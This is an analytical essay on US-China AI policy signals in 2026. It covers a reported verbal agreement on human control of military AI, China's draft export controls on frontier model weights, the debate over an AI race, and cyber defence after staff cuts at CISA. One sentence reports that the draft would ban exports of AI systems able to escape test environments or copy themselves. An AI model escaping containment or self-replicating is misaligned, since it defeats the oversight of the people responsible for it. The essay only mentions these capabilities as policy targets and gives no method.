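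Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". He counted this among the trip's main achievements (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

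The public evidence for the military agreement is one American official's description of a conversation. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. According to Xinhua's account, which Rediff quotes, Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. This is much more general than the agreement the official described, and the quoted passage mentions neither weapons nor an agreement.

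The two countries had done better in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons and both governments included this in their published accounts. Publishing a promise constrains a leader a little, because breaking it becomes embarrassing. After Shenzhen, by contrast, either side could say that it remembered the conversation differently.

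The wording is also vague. Bessent did not define a major military action, and a soldier who approves a computer's suggestions every few seconds is involved in the decisions without really making them. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's military wants AI in order to act faster than its opponents. He fears that without clear limits, commanders under pressure will come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

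Chinese planners will probably pay more attention to what the Pentagon buys than to a remark in Shenzhen. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. Such a command could keep people in charge of major operations, so it doesn't break the understanding. But it takes staff and money, which makes it a more credible signal than a remark. A law would be more credible still. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June to preserve human responsibility for military decisions, but Congress has passed neither.

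In his own account of the meeting, Trump announced "joint guardrails" and said both leaders wanted moderate safety rules, but he also repeated that whoever wins AI wins.

### China's draft export controls

Between the two summits, China sent a signal of its own. On 16 October its commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The draft would ban the export of some of these technologies and require a licence for others.

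The restricted group includes the weights and source code of frontier models. A model would qualify if it took at least 10^26 calculations to train, had at least two trillion parameters or ranked among the world's top ten on measures such as performance or use. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the largest Chinese training runs so far have used about a fifth of that much computing, but that four Chinese models have enough parameters to qualify. California's SB 53 and Biden's 2023 AI order also use the 10^26 threshold.

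The immediate burden on Chinese companies is small. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps, and that the controls would not cover technology already in the public domain. New open-source exports would get simplified licensing. But exporters had to start registering their transfers at once. ChinaTalk found no precedent for that in earlier revisions of the list, and thinks Beijing wants the data before it decides what to license.

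A Chinese ministry spokesperson offered foreigners reassurance, calling the revision routine and saying that it did not target any particular country, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Global Times is a party-run newspaper, and its English edition is for readers abroad. The article also quotes Cui Fan, a professor in Beijing, who made the revision sound less routine. He complained that certain countries restrict China's research while forcing it to transfer technology, and said the list would help stop others from "cherry-picking" the most advanced Chinese work.

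The ministry also said that it wanted to keep AI under human control and prevent attacks on infrastructure. Part of the draft fits this explanation. According to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, it would ban exports of AI systems that are very good at writing malicious code, escaping from test environments or copying themselves. A government that cared about safety would ban those exports, but it might also ban them to gain leverage.

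The rest of the list helps distinguish the two motives. The Indian Express's *China’s AI export order is a switch, not a wall* points out that the list covers chip designs and large computing clusters, which carry no risk of misuse, and that solar technology is in the same package. It concludes that Beijing has given itself a way to slow the flow of Chinese AI whenever it likes. Ryan Etzcorn, a China consultant quoted in The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), took the message to be that "steadier relations with the West do not mean it will stand still".

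Safety and leverage are probably both motives for the Chinese list, as they were in Washington in 2022. If American officials took the list as proof of hostility, they would be drawing the same conclusion they think Beijing was wrong to draw from the American one.

The controls were not a quick reply to the Washington summit, either. Reuters had reported in July that the authorities were talking with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the best Chinese models.

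### Whether China is racing

American officials take for granted that China is in the race. "We must stay ahead," Bessent said in his CNBC interview. Anthropic sees Chinese labs as determined competitors that smuggle chips and copy American models to keep up.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher whom Rendall and colleagues quote, writes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which gain from subsidies and light regulation. Rendall and colleagues compare these companies to earlier groups that had privileged information and an interest in exaggerating foreign threats. They also cite a 2025 ChinaTalk essay, *Is China racing to AGI?*, as evidence that China isn't obviously trying to reach AGI first.

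Triolo writes in The Cairo Review that China's leading AI companies have few or no military links and work on civilian uses. He fears that talk of an arms race is self-fulfilling. He thinks that in 2025 officials in Beijing knew of the American idea of a decisive advantage but had probably not thought through what it meant.

The two camps disagree partly because they mean different things by "the race". China's government said in its 2017 national plan that it wanted to lead the world in AI. Chinese companies are trying to catch American ones, and Alibaba said in September 2026 that it would build models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters. But there is no public evidence of a government crash programme to reach superintelligence before the United States. American officials often treat the national plan and the companies' efforts as proof of such a programme, while some critics use the lack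 of evidence for one to suggest that Americans invented the whole competition.

A secret programme is possible. If an analyst thinks there is a 40 per cent chance of one, and that it would escape notice half the time, finding no sign of it should lower the estimate only to 25 per cent. A large programme would be hard to hide, because China is short of good chips and would have to take many of them from its own companies. Satellites would also see a very large data centre, and Brundage and Werner expect that a Chinese leadership which felt its survival was at stake would build one using 5 or 10 gigawatts of power, as much as several large power stations produce.

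The critics argued that the AI competition lacks the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. That argument has since weakened, because China's October draft would add some of those controls and a limit on foreign access to unreleased models would add some of the secrecy. Nevertheless, ChinaTalk describes Chinese labs as fast followers that have gained users and trust by publishing their models. A government preparing to rush to superintelligence would presumably end that practice, but the draft gives most open-source exports an easier path.

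The critics' warning that American behaviour could start a race deserves more weight than their claim that no race exists. Chinese leaders responded in 2017 and after 2022 to what Americans had built and withheld, but there is much less evidence that they respond to slogans.

### What weak defences tell attackers

A country also sends signals through what it leaves unprotected. Many people in Washington believe that weakness invites attack, and that adversaries saw the cuts at CISA, which lost a third of its staff, as a sign that the United States does not take defence seriously. This view combines two claims, that attackers notice weak targets and that foreign governments notice weak policy.

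Attackers notice weak targets. When PHP's maintainers released their patch in October, attempts to exploit the flaw started within minutes. Criminals also time attacks for when fewer staff are working. The security company Mandiant found in 2020 that about three-quarters of the ransomware attacks it studied began at night or at weekends. In 2021 the FBI and CISA warned of attacks around holidays, after criminals hit the fuel company Colonial Pipeline and the meat producer JBS on holiday weekends.

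States also look for weak targets, but they usually have a motive first. In November 2023 hackers linked to Iran took over equipment at several American water utilities, including one in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. They chose the equipment because it was made in Israel, and they got into the devices that were poorly secured, many of which were on the internet with a default password or none.

China's best-known operation against American infrastructure began long before the cuts at CISA. In February 2024 American agencies said that a Chinese group called Volt Typhoon had kept access to some networks for at least five years. Beijing evidently wanted that access while CISA was growing, so a strong agency did not deter it. North Korea steals to pay for its government and would presumably keep stealing whatever the United States spent on defence, though better security might push its hackers towards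 other victims. Russia shelters criminal gangs that choose their own targets and have even less reason to study American budgets.

The claim that foreign governments attacked more because of the cuts is still unproven. Nobody has published an intercepted message, a leaked plan or a defector's account that supports it. Attacks have risen since September, but they rose in Britain too, so the rise doesn't show that the cuts were the cause. A shift by the same groups from British to American targets after CISA lost staff would be better evidence. Many of the autumn's attacks also relied on automated tools, which don't depend on anyone's opinion of American resolve.

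Frudd reports that in November Bessent said every AI-based attack comes from Chinese models, and that American labs can best protect the country by staying at the frontier. The first claim is wrong, since Anthropic has disclosed attacks that used Claude. Staying at the frontier might deter a government considering a major attack, but it would not deter a criminal who had found a hospital with an old password.

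Stronger defences could also reassure China. Brundage and Werner suggest that the US government pay to repair open-source software on a large scale. Chinese companies use the same software, so they would benefit too, and the patches couldn't be used to attack China. The repairs would also be a credible signal of peaceful intent, because each one removes a flaw that American spies could have used. If Beijing thought a hostile United States only half as likely to fund these repairs as a peaceful one, seeing them would lower its estimate of the chance that the United States is hostile from 40 to 25 per cent. The signal would be weakened, however, because Chinese officials can see which flaws Americans repair but not which ones the NSA has found and kept secret.
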